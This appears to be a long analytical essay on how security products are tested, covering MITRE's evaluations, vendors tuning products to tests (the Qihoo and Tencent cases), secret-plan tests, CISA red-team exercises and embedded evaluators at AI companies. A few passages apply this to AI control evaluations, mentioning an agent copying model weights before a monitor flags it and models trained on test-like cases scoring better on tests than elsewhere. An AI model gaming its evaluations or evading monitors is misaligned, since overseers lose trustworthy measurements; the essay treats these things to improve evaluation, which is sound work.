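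AV-Comparatives also runs a detection test. Products face a 14-stage attack with blocking switched off, and the testers distinguish immediate alerts from telemetry that an analyst would have to investigate. Separate scenarios contain harmless administrative work. AV-Comparatives (2026) promises "no cherry-picking and no interpretation gap", which could be a reply to MITRE's critics. Nine products earned certificates in 2026, but AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) lists only certified products. Vendors whose products fail get their feedback in private.

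Keeping failures private probably makes vendors more willing to enter, and they can still learn from the result. But a buyer who doesn't see a product on the list can't tell whether it failed or never took part. A vendor could also enter every year and advertise only the years it passed. A product with a one-in-three chance of passing each year would have about a 70% chance of earning at least one certificate in three years. AV-Comparatives stops vendors from picking their favourite metric, but its published results are still selective because they leave out failures.

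NSS Labs, an American testing company, took the opposite approach and published poor ratings under the vendors' names. In 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court to block publication of a test of its product, arguing among other things that the test was incomplete. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the results with a low rating. In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and an industry body that sets testing standards, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent tests. NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in 2019. NSS Labs withdrew the rating and acknowledged that its results were inaccurate and that it had not configured the product properly. The company closed in 2020.

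A statement negotiated in a settlement is weak evidence of who was right. But the case does show that when a tester publishes a bad verdict against the vendor's wishes, any doubt about the set-up can lead to a lawsuit. A small testing company may not be able to afford one. MITRE avoids most of this risk by working with vendors on the configuration, letting them comment on the results and leaving the verdict to others. However, this gives vendors more influence over the test.

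### Why vendors left

Thirty vendors took part in 2022, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part in that year's round, although it had advertised its previous result six months earlier. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, all three said they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers.

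MITRE's Charles Clancy accepted that the test takes a lot of vendors' time and staff, but added two reasons for which MITRE was responsible. It may have made the 2025 round too hard, and it had stopped holding the annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Vishal Santharam of ManageEngine, which was developing its own EDR product, said the alert counts MITRE introduced in 2024 and the 2025 cloud scenario made extra work for vendors.

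Others thought the test had lost its purpose. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called it "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security. He suggested that budget cuts at MITRE had given some of them a chance to step back. CrowdStrike nevertheless took part in 2025 and advertised its perfect results. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck called the test a giant distraction from building better products.

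No single explanation fits all the evidence. The number of participants first fell in 2024, from about 30 to 19, so the difficulty of the 2025 round cannot explain that fall. A shortage of resources is plausible for 2025, but Palo Alto Networks evidently still had resources for some tests, since it was on AV-Comparatives' list of certified products in 2026 and, as Poireault reports, also joined SE Labs' PIVOT programme. CrowdStrike may have had a more specific reason to miss the 2024 round. According to an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to work there, the test was due shortly after the global outage of July 2024, which involved the company's EDR product.

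The vendors' incentives probably explain more. Chelmo says teams spend months preparing, a great result is a major marketing opportunity, and a poor one means months of damage control. A vendor that has already advertised a near-perfect score has little to gain from another and could lose a lot if it does worse. This would explain why companies as successful as SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left. A weak vendor also has a reason to stay away, because its poor results will be public even though MITRE doesn't rank them.

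Such departures make the results harder to interpret. According to Techzine, two thirds of the participants in 2024 detected less than half of the attack, whereas in 2025 the average was almost 100%. Techzine concludes that the test has become outdated, since a good exam should produce a range of marks, but Clancy thought it had become too hard. The change in participants may explain much of the contradiction. Suppose six products score 95% and 13 score 40%, so the average is 57%. If the 13 leave, the average rises to 95% without any change in the test or the remaining products.

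### What MITRE changed for 2026

MITRE responded by promising vendors more say. Clancy said the vendor forum would return for 2026, and Trifiletti invited contributors to join forums and advisory councils that would help shape the exercise, its objectives and its metrics. This may bring vendors back, and testers need their knowledge of their products. But vendors also benefit from metrics that favor those products. They could reasonably point out a flaw in a false-positive check, for example, but they should not decide whether MITRE publishes the result.

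In February 2026 MITRE (2026) also announced an advisory council for ATT&CK. Its 12 members include two people from MITRE, staff of Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and representatives of a bank, a hospital company, a university and the US government's cybersecurity agency. It can make recommendations but has no governing authority. Poireault presents the council as part of MITRE's response to the evaluations' troubles, since the ATT&CK programme includes the evaluations. However, MITRE's announcement concerns the ATT&CK catalogue and does not mention the evaluations, so the council may do little about how MITRE reports test results.

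The change that affects those results most directly is the unified scoring framework, which the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense advertised together with "no vendor-controlled results". VectorCertain, which says it has enrolled, expects a composite score that measures how completely a product stops an attacker. If that is right, MITRE will have largely given up its old policy of not ranking products, because anyone can sort products by a composite score and vendors will quickly do so.

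The promise of results that vendors do not control also departs, at least in tone, from the collaboration that MITRE Engenuity used to emphasise. It could mean that vendors can no longer improve their published figures through retests, or only that MITRE will present the figures itself, and either change would address a real complaint.

Field Effect (2026), a company that monitors its customers' security, announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round for the second time in a row, although it was not among the 11 companies in the 2025 enterprise round. It may have meant another of MITRE's evaluations. MITRE published its last two sets of enterprise results in the second week of December, so the first scores under the new framework may appear at the same time in 2026.

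### Whether a ranking would have helped

A ranking would have given buyers a result that no vendor had chosen. But whoever produces a ranking has to decide how many missed substeps are as bad as one false alarm, and vendors would adjust their products to that formula. A company with a large team of analysts and a company with none would get the same advice. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. In the 2022 round, a product that flagged 108 substeps would have ranked above one that flagged 107, even if it did so only because MITRE happened to include one particular procedure.

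Yet MITRE's policy did not remove the competition it was meant to avoid. Vendors still prepared for the test as a contest and advertised the results as victories. Because MITRE hadn't said which figures mattered, each vendor could choose its own after seeing the data. Medical researchers who choose a trial's main outcome afterward can likewise usually find one on which the drug worked, so journals expect them to register it in advance.

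MITRE could do the same without ranking anyone. Before each round, it could name a few figures it would publish for every product, such as the share of all substeps flagged before any configuration change, the share of harmless checks that caused an alarm, and the stage at which the product blocked each attack. Buyers could weigh these figures according to their needs. Vendors could still advertise other figures, but readers could have compared CrowdStrike's 100% with an official figure of about 40%, and journalists could have asked the company to explain the difference.

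A fixed set of figures would not settle whether a product is good enough. For that, MITRE would need a threshold like AV-Comparatives', and one threshold would be hard to justify for both a bank and a small school. Fixed figures would also give vendors a definite target, but vendors have already been optimizing for the test. If the figures included false alarms, a vendor could no longer look perfect by alerting on everything.

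A control evaluation often has no rival products to rank, but the developer can still pick a flattering unit of counting. It could call a monitor 100% effective for flagging at least one action in every attack, even if the flag comes after the agent has copied the model's weights. Evaluators should therefore decide before the test what counts as a detection and what result would be good enough for the safety claim. They should publish the full counts, including the scenarios they dropped and the results from before the developer adjusted the monitor. They should also state which claims the results support, because otherwise the developer will probably make that judgment.

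## Tuning to a known test plan, and tests that keep the plan secret

A vendor can pick a flattering figure after a test, but it can also do a lot beforehand to raise its scores. Some of that preparation improves the product for every customer. The rest is tuning to the test, and readers can't tell from a published score alone how much of the preparation was tuning.

### What vendors know before a MITRE test

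Sophos calls MITRE's enterprise rounds "open book" because participants know in advance which group the red team will imitate. They also receive a list of the techniques in scope. MITRE does not tell them which of those techniques the red team will use, as Lex Crumpton, the evaluations' technical lead, explains in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

How much the list helps a vendor depends on its length. The early rounds used about 50 of the catalogue's roughly 190 techniques. A list of 60 would let a vendor ignore more than two thirds of the catalogue, while a list of 150 would hardly help.

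Kaspersky, a security company that took part in the APT29 round, argues that the group's name gives no serious advantage either, because the red team can carry out a technique in many ways. This is partly right, but vendors can use the name to choose which public reports to read, and MITRE builds its scenarios from such reports. The 2025 Mustang Panda scenario, for instance, opened much like an attack described in a recent report by Trend Micro, itself a participant. A vendor with a rule for each procedure in reports like that one would have been well prepared.

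### Ways to raise the score

The easiest way to prepare is to write narrow detection rules that match the announced group's published methods. Chelmo makes the more serious allegation that many vendors in the 2023 Turla round fed a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool into their products' threat intelligence, but names no vendor and gives no source. A product prepared this way could recognise MITRE's malware immediately, which would be of little use to a customer facing the real Turla.

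Vendors can also turn up a product's sensitivity for a test. Forrester says that settings which alert on everything have skewed results in the past, and Chelmo reports accusations that vendors used configurations too demanding for a customer's computers. Palo Alto Networks, a participant, welcomed the false-positive checks of 2024 as a guard against this tactic. Those checks caught some products that alerted on most of the harmless activity, but customers may have had the same noisy settings, so the results don't show that anyone changed the settings for the test.

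Third, a vendor can have staff watch the test. Many products send data to the vendor's cloud service, where staff can see attacks arriving and adjust the product within hours. In *Cheating in security testing*, an SE Labs podcast from about 2022, company head Simon Edwards says SE Labs has seen vendors agree to leave a test alone and then secretly put whole teams to work on it. He names no vendor but is describing first-hand experience. SE Labs sometimes responds by departing from its schedule, to keep the team waiting, and by continuing to attack after the test seems to have ended. If the product does much worse once the team has apparently gone home, SE Labs has reason to suspect that people were helping it.

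Richard Ford, a former tester whom Edwards interviews, points out that some of this is normal business. Vendors give extra attention to large or unhappy customers, and they may tune a product by hand during a new customer's first month. If a vendor does the same for a test, the results fairly represent that first month but may overstate what the customer gets later.

MITRE had a related problem in the APT29 round, when it tried to test managed services, in which a vendor's analysts monitor the customer's network. CyCraft, another participant, thought the results were rightly controversial, because analysts who already know who the attacker is and what they have done can see things in the data that they would otherwise miss. MITRE dropped that part of the test in the next round.

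The evidence is best for the fourth route, changing the product during the test and trying again, because MITRE labels the resulting detections as configuration changes. Palo Alto Networks advises readers not to judge a product by those detections, since a real security team can't replay an attack. But the label covers only changes made during the test, so a vendor that spends three months beforehand writing rules for the announced group, and then changes nothing during the test, gets no label. Field Effect says it makes no "scenario-specific adjustments" for MITRE's evaluations, but readers of the results have no way to confirm this.

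Gofman's remark about "vendor theater" is much weaker evidence than any of this, because it is the opinion of a competing vendor's employee and doesn't identify a particular product or change.

### Two documented cases from 2015

The strongest evidence of tuning comes from antivirus testing. In 2015 three laboratories, AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in the UK, withdrew all the certifications and rankings they had given that year to Qihoo 360, a Chinese company. They explained why in a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. The products Qihoo submitted for testing had Bitdefender's detection engine turned on and Qihoo's own engine turned off. As far as the laboratories could determine, users in Qihoo's main markets got the reverse. According to the laboratories' test data, this gave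 those users considerably less protection and probably more false positives. Users could have changed the settings, but most people never do, so most tests require the default settings.

After several requests, Qihoo confirmed to the laboratories that the two configurations differed. In public, it called the accusation "without merit", Computerworld reported. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that Qihoo also left the three laboratories' tests and denied having shipped a different version. Qihoo argued that China's software market is unusual, and that popular add-ons which the laboratories treat as malware have legitimate uses there. That might justify special settings for Chinese users, but it doesn't explain why the laboratories received settings that most of those users did not have.

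The laboratories also found labels naming test laboratories inside products from Qihoo and two other Chinese companies, Baidu and Tencent. They found no evidence that the labels gave Baidu or Tencent a significant advantage, so they accepted both companies' explanations. But at that point they had checked only the protection tests. When AV-TEST checked its speed tests, which measure how much a product slows the computer down, it found that Tencent had been cheating.

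AV-TEST had become suspicious because Tencent's results improved sharply from one month to the next. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, explained the method in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. Tencent's product recognised the programs that AV-TEST used for its measurements by file name, such as "AcroRd32.exe" for Adobe's PDF reader, and did not scan them. Each month Tencent extended its list of file names to cover exactly the programs in the next benchmark. When AV-TEST renamed its programs, the product's performance fell significantly.

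This tuning could have harmed customers. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) points out that malware hidden in an exempted file would have escaped scanning. In the same article, John Hawes of Virus Bulletin explained that testers struggled to keep a benchmark secret because Tencent's software had many channels that sent data from users' machines back to the company.

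Exposing Qihoo and Tencent required different checks. A laboratory can detect a special test version, like Qihoo's, by getting its copy the way a customer would. Chelmo recommends this for MITRE's evaluations too, citing researchers at the University of Piraeus who tested products from a reseller. The laboratory still has to be careful where it gets the copy, because Qihoo had also put the test configuration on pages of its website that seemed public. Getting a customer's copy would not have exposed Tencent, because its exemptions were in all its recent public versions. AV-TEST confirmed those exemptions by changing the test.

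Both cases are more than ten years old and concern ordinary antivirus products. They show that vendors have altered products to do well in tests, but not how many of MITRE's participants do so.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a product detects 60% of attacks, whichever technique the attacker uses. Before an announced test, the vendor writes new rules for two thirds of the listed techniques. Each rule reliably detects the published procedure for its technique, and the red team uses those procedures. The expected score is:

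- Techniques with a new rule: 2/3 × 100% ≈ 67%
- Other listed techniques: 1/3 × 60% = 20%
- Total: ≈ 87%

Against techniques that aren't on the list, the product still detects 60%. A customer who takes 87% as the general detection rate would expect the product to miss 13 of every 100 such attacks, but it would miss 40.

The example assumes that the vendor picks techniques without knowing its own weaknesses. A vendor that first tested its product against the listed techniques could write rules only for the ones it missed. If it missed 40% of them, rules for that 40% would be enough for a perfect score.

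Testers can expose the gap with held-out procedures, which carry out the listed techniques in ways the vendor could not have prepared for. The result depends on how general the new rules are.

| The new rules detect | Announced procedures | Held-out procedures for the same techniques | Techniques not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the announced procedures | 87% | 60% | 60% |
| Half of the held-out procedures as well | 87% | 73% | 60% |
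| All of the held-out procedures as well | 87% | 87% | 60% |

The middle row assumes that the product detects 60% of the procedures its new rules miss. An ordinary announced test would give all three products the same score, although the third vendor has done far more for its customers than the first.

The comparison is fair only if the held-out procedures are no harder to detect than the announced ones. To ensure this, testers could prepare all the procedures first and then choose at random which to announce. They would also need many procedures, because with only ten of each kind, the narrow rules would detect about nine announced procedures and six held-out ones, a difference that could easily be luck. With 100 of each, the rules would detect about 87 and 60, a difference very unlikely to be luck.

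MITRE already does something similar when it carries out the same technique by different methods to test what MITRE Engenuity calls the depth of coverage. But the results do not separate the procedures that vendors could have expected from the rest. An outsider could try to separate them by checking, for each substep, whether a public report had described the procedure before the test. The earlier example of Archive Collected Data suggests that the difference between the two groups could be large, since almost every product stopped recording that technique when the procedure changed. But the cause may have been narrow sensors rather than tuning.

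### When preparation helps customers

MITRE considers preparation legitimate. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that the test gives vendors an opportunity to upgrade their products beforehand and after they get the results. Crumpton describes the evaluations as a collaboration meant more to improve products and defences than to give grades. On this view, a vendor that reads up on Turla and closes the gaps it finds has done what MITRE wanted.

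Whether customers benefit depends on the kind of fix. Donohue's *Crude OilRig* describes a MITRE test in which the red team stole passwords with Mimikatz, a well-known tool for that purpose, under the file name m64.exe. A rule matching that file name would detect the test and little else. A rule matching the commands people type into Mimikatz would also detect real intruders who use the tool in its usual form. A rule matching any program that opens lsass.exe could detect password theft with other tools too, but would produce more false positives. Any of the three rules could have produced an alert at the right moment in that test.

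Many rules fall in between. If a vendor writes a rule for a procedure that the announced group really uses, its customers are safer from that group until the group changes its method, which may happen within a few weeks or take years.

So MITRE's defence holds only if vendors make general fixes rather than writing rules that recognise the test. An announced test gives them little reason to prefer general fixes, which take more work and tend to cause more false alarms. Buyers can't see which kind of fix a score reflects, so the test can be a poor basis for comparing vendors even if it is a good exercise for them.

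### A secret attacker that participants recognised

MITRE has also run a test with a secret plan. When it returned to testing managed services in 2022, it did not disclose the attacker or the techniques beforehand. According to SoS-VO's *MITRE Engenuity Launches Evaluations for Security Service Providers*, participants knew only that the attack would take place during business hours within a two-week period. VentureBeat called this the most realistic kind of evaluation and said vendors had gamed tests with announced plans, but it gave no example.

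The attacker was OilRig, a group that researchers link to the Iranian government, and some participants soon guessed this. Donohue reports that analysts at Red Canary, one of the participating companies, saw that the first malicious file came from a website whose name alluded to a Persian poem, and that the file installed a program with a name from OilRig's past campaigns. They also knew that MITRE usually picks famous groups. About six hours after the first download, the intruder brought in a password-stealing program that matched one of OilRig's, and the analysts became almost certain. The attack continued for two more days, so they had time to look for OilRig's usual next moves. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike identified the group in under 13 minutes.

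This is partly realistic, because real intruders leave clues that good analysts use. But Donohue concedes that some doubt would have remained in a real case, since another group could have used the same malware. Knowing MITRE's habits also made the guess easier. The more faithfully testers copy a well-documented group, the sooner participants will recognise it. Testers could combine methods from several groups, but the attack would then resemble any real attacker's less closely.

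Some vendors still scored high when the plan was secret. Red Canary detected 82.9% of the substeps, and CrowdStrike reported 75 of the 76 events. Comparing these figures with those from the enterprise rounds can't measure tuning, because the attack was different and human analysts took part. Measuring tuning directly would require running the same attack against the same product twice, with only one of the vendor's teams told the plan in advance.

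### SE Labs' PIVOT

SE Labs now tests security products against the methods of known attack groups without naming the groups until testing is complete. Its *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* describes the test, PIVOT, as covering full attack chains, from the first break-in to data theft or destruction. SE Labs records whether each product stopped the attack, what the product detected, how far the attacker got, and how much a defender could work out afterwards.

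Vendors can read the general methodology before the test and know when the test starts and ends, but SE Labs gives no notice of individual attacks. SE Labs encourages vendors to submit the settings a typical customer would have, and forbids artificial ones. Simon Reed of Sophos, one of the participants, welcomed PIVOT as a way to identify vendors that are "just tuning for test conditions".

SE Labs first ran a private pilot whose participants included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro. It used the findings and the vendors' comments to refine the public test, PIVOT 27, for which it names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. That list may be incomplete, so the absence of Cisco and Trend Micro does not show that they dropped out. But a private pilot does let vendors see their results before deciding whether to enter the public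 test, and outsiders cannot tell whether a poor result kept any of them out.

Poireault reports that testing was to run from July to October 2026, with results due in January 2027. Before publication, SE Labs is letting analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester examine its evidence and add their own interpretation. Edwards says this means security managers don't have to choose between believing SE Labs and believing the vendors.

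The design removes the most obvious opportunity for tuning, because a vendor cannot write rules for a group it doesn't know about. It does less to stop vendors from learning during the test. Over four months, a product could send data about the first attacks to its maker, whose staff might identify the group and prepare for the rest. SE Labs could check for this by repeating some early attacks at the end, much as it compares the start and end of its other tests. If a product missed an attack in July but detected it in October, the vendor would have either learned from the test or made an ordinary improvement. Running a new variant of the attack on the same day as the repeat would help distinguish the two.

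### What secrecy costs

When a laboratory keeps its test plan secret, outsiders cannot point out mistakes before the test, and afterwards they depend on what the laboratory chooses to release. Sophos could compare MITRE's scenarios with real attacks because the details were available. SE Labs has promised public results and a review by two firms, which is a real check, but it has not said in its announcements that it will publish attack scripts for others to rerun.

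Testers can keep a plan secret until the attack is over and then publish it, so that anyone can study or repeat the attack. When MITRE (2024) released the results of its second managed-services round, it said that its emulation plans were freely accessible.

However, once a scenario is public, a better score on it may only reflect practice, although MITRE Engenuity presents repeatability as a way to measure a product's gradual improvement. Keeping the scenario unpublished for another year doesn't fully solve this, because the products tested on it have probably sent data about it to their makers. A tester who wants a secret test every year therefore needs new attacks every year, which makes the yearly results hard to compare.

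The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, offers a compromise. Under the standard it describes, vendors may review the test plan and raise concerns beforehand, and they promise not to interfere while the test runs. The plan can explain the method and scoring without listing the attacks. So far, few vendors accept the full arrangement. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q3 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists two vendors that chose to become participants, who give formal assurances in return for guaranteed rights, and 19 that SE Labs included without that status.

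A secret test also requires more trust in the tester, and much of the money for commercial testing comes from vendors. SE Labs says in *Public and private testing* that most of its work is private. It funds comparative tests by selling consultancy to vendors, and it refuses to publish a comparison sponsored by one of the competitors. Vendors must agree to publication before a comparative test starts. For a report on a single product, the vendor pays and can decide after seeing the result whether to publish it.

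SE Labs also runs attacks while a vendor's developers adjust their product. It sensibly publishes no reports on that work, because they would be misleading. But a vendor that buys this help presumably learns something about how SE Labs attacks, which could be useful in a later test even if SE Labs reveals nothing about that test's plan.

The arrangement is not unusual. AV-Comparatives' *How are you funded?* lists public money from the European Union and the Austrian state of Tyrol, as well as fees from vendors for consultancy and for the right to use its logos. Vendors can enter its public tests for free. A vendor is unlikely to pay to display the logo after a bad result, so the laboratory has some financial interest in good ones. But it also has a reputation to protect, and in 2015 it was one of the three laboratories that publicly punished Qihoo. Vendor funding therefore doesn't prove bias,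 but it is a good reason to let outsiders inspect the evidence.

A control evaluator has to decide which parts of a test to disclose, to whom and when. The AI developer needs the threat model and the scoring rules early enough to object to them. No one who can adjust the monitor or retrain the agent should see the procedures until the test is over, because a model trained on test-like cases may also do better on the test than elsewhere. Someone independent of the developer should still review the procedures beforehand, since a secret test can be badly designed too.

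## Red teams inside working organisations

A product can do well in a fair and secret test and still fail to protect a company that buys it. In most tests the vendor installs and configures the product, and the testers look at everything it reports. A customer may have left it off some machines, loosened a setting that got in somebody's way, or hired too few people to read the alerts. A red team can find these problems only by attacking the customer's network.

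### From an alert to a response

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's alerts and decides what to do about them. An alert stops an intruder only if the product is running on the right machine, someone in the SOC recognises the alert as real, and that person has the authority to act, for instance by cutting the machine off from the network. Suppose that:

- the product flags 95% of intrusions on machines where it runs properly
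- it runs properly on 90% of the machines that intruders use
- analysts recognise 50% of the resulting alerts in time
- analysts have the authority to act in 60% of those cases

The organisation then stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60, or about 26%, of intrusions. The table shows what it would gain by improving one figure at a time.

| Improvement | Intrusions stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The product flags every intrusion | 27% |
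| The product runs properly on every machine | 29% |
| Analysts recognise 90% of the alerts in time | 46% |
| Analysts always have the authority to act | 43% |

These figures are invented. If the failures tend to affect the same intrusions, the organisation stops somewhat more than 26% of intrusions. A product test measures only the 95%, and in this example even a perfect product would stop few additional intrusions.

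### Two organisations, one red team

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team exercises in working organisations. In August 2026 it published an advisory, "A Tale of Two SOCs", about two exercises it had carried out at the same time with similar methods. One was at an organisation in the government services sector and the other at one in the water sector. CISA did not name either organisation. Both had asked for the exercise, according to the trade publication GRC Report.

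The next table summarises the outcomes described in The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) and by GRC Report. Whoever controls an organisation's domain, its central login system, can get into most of its network.

| | Government organisation | Water organisation |
|---|---|---|
| First intrusion | The red team reached four workstations and nobody noticed | The SOC isolated each affected workstation within 2 to 20 minutes |
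| How the red team continued | It used the access it had gained | Insiders ran its software for it on an ordinary machine |
| How far it got | Full control of the domain, three sensitive business systems, cloud resources | Full control of the domain, sensitive business systems, cloud resources, and the edge of the industrial network |
| Later detection | None | The SOC caught and quarantined some of the activity |

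Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that the government organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards. By then the red team had been reading the security team's email to check whether anyone suspected anything.

The staff detected nothing, although the software had raised alerts about the red team. Those alerts were mixed in with thousands of false positives from normal business, many of which were rated more severe. Suppose the analysts could check 200 of 4,000 alerts. If they picked at random, each real alert would have a 5% chance of being checked. If they sensibly started with the most severe, and more than 200 false positives outranked the real alerts, they would not check any real ones.

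Analysts looked at one real alert, about a server the red team had used. They could not find out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as a false positive. An alert like that would probably have counted in the product's favour in one of MITRE's detection tests, because MITRE scores what the product shows its user and has no analyst who might dismiss the alert.

CISA also found problems that a better detection rule would not have fixed. The analysts had no procedures for escalating suspicious cases and little authority to act themselves. The organisation had several SOCs and several endpoint products, and none of the SOCs could see what the others saw.

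### How well the water organisation did

Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, treats the result as a pass for one organisation and a fail for the other, which is right only for the first intrusion. CISA also wanted to know what would happen if an intruder did get past the water organisation's SOC, so it switched to an assumed breach. A few "trusted agents", people at the organisation who knew about the exercise, gave the red team the access it would otherwise have gained by breaking in. The red team then found much the same weaknesses as at the government organisation, including passwords stored in readable form, and took over the domain here too. It did not enter the industrial systems, because the machine it reached at their edge blocked outgoing internet connections.

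The water organisation's network was easy to take over from inside, so the organisation depended heavily on fast analysts to stop intruders at the start. If its SOC stopped 90% of attempts, an intruder who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 65% chance of getting in at least once. The SOC also caught some later activity, so an intruder who got in might not have stayed in.

CISA attributes the difference between the two outcomes to people and processes. Comparing two exercises supports this better than a single exercise would, because the red team, the period and many of the technical weaknesses were similar. But the organisations also differed in their sector, their products and presumably their budgets. Even if they had been a random sample, one success in two would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Both had volunteered, so the sample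 was not random.

Earlier exercises make the government organisation look less unusual. CISA (2023) described an assessment in which the red team gained lasting access to a large critical-infrastructure organisation with a mature approach to security, and moved between its geographically separate sites. In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, another organisation that had asked for a test noticed some of the activity but responded too slowly, and it had relied too much on EDR. These cases do not show how common such failures are, because an exercise with a striking lesson is more likely to become an advisory.

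### Who chooses the attack and who knows about it

Defenders who know about an exercise will watch their screens more closely than usual. In early 2023 CISA tested a federal agency under a programme called SILENTSHIELD, which begins with a long, unannounced simulation of an attack by a foreign state. According to CISA, this phase measures how long an intruder could remain in the network. The red team then works directly with the defenders. This order lets CISA measure how the defenders normally perform before the agency gets the benefits of a purple team exercise.

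Banks in the European Union have a more formal version under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank introduced in 2018. EU law has since made similar tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios. A small control team inside the bank chooses among them, and the financial authority must agree to the plan. An outside red team then attacks the bank's live systems over several months without the defenders' knowledge.

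| Test | Who chooses the scenario | Who knows beforehand | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's enterprise rounds | MITRE | Vendors know the group and the techniques in scope | Everyone |
| CISA's exercises | CISA's red team | A few people at the organisation | The organisation, and sometimes the public, without the organisation's name |
| TIBER-EU | The bank's control team, with the authority's agreement | The control team, the testers and the authority | Mainly the bank and the authority |

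The bank's control team knows which systems matter most and can stop the test if it endangers customers. But it has a motive to choose scenarios that the bank will withstand, so the authority's agreement to them matters. The public learns much less from TIBER-EU tests than from MITRE's. A bank can allow an attack on its live systems partly because it knows the findings will stay confidential, and the authority can follow up on weaknesses, which readers of a public report could not do.

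### Outside evaluators in AI companies

The closest counterpart in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with some of the access employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who receives only a finished model cannot examine these procedures. CISA's exercises illustrate the point well. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

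In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and report reasoned conclusions about it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture among its evaluators.

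OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

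The most detailed terms are in two assessors' own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
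| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
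| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control of its report and can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

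Some of the restrictions apply to the evidence that outsiders most need. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. Under Transluce's terms, the public will learn nothing from its work on such models. The committee will see the results, which could still influence the company, but a regulator or customer would have to trust the committee.

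Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. A company has good reasons to want this restriction, since an employee may be mistaken or speak too freely. But an evaluator would probably learn from staff that analysts lack authority or don't know where to report a problem, which is the kind of failure CISA found at the government organisation. If OpenAI declines to confirm such a finding, Apollo Research can at least say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

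The principles OpenAI published in September also allow time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is normal practice in computer security, where publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. The delay works best with a fixed deadline, because otherwise a company can keep making fixes until the report no longer describes the current system.

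### What the reports have contained so far

An evaluator may be allowed to publish its conclusions but not the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still cannot check METR's reading of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

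Redaction did not always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. The difference may be due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are commercially valuable.

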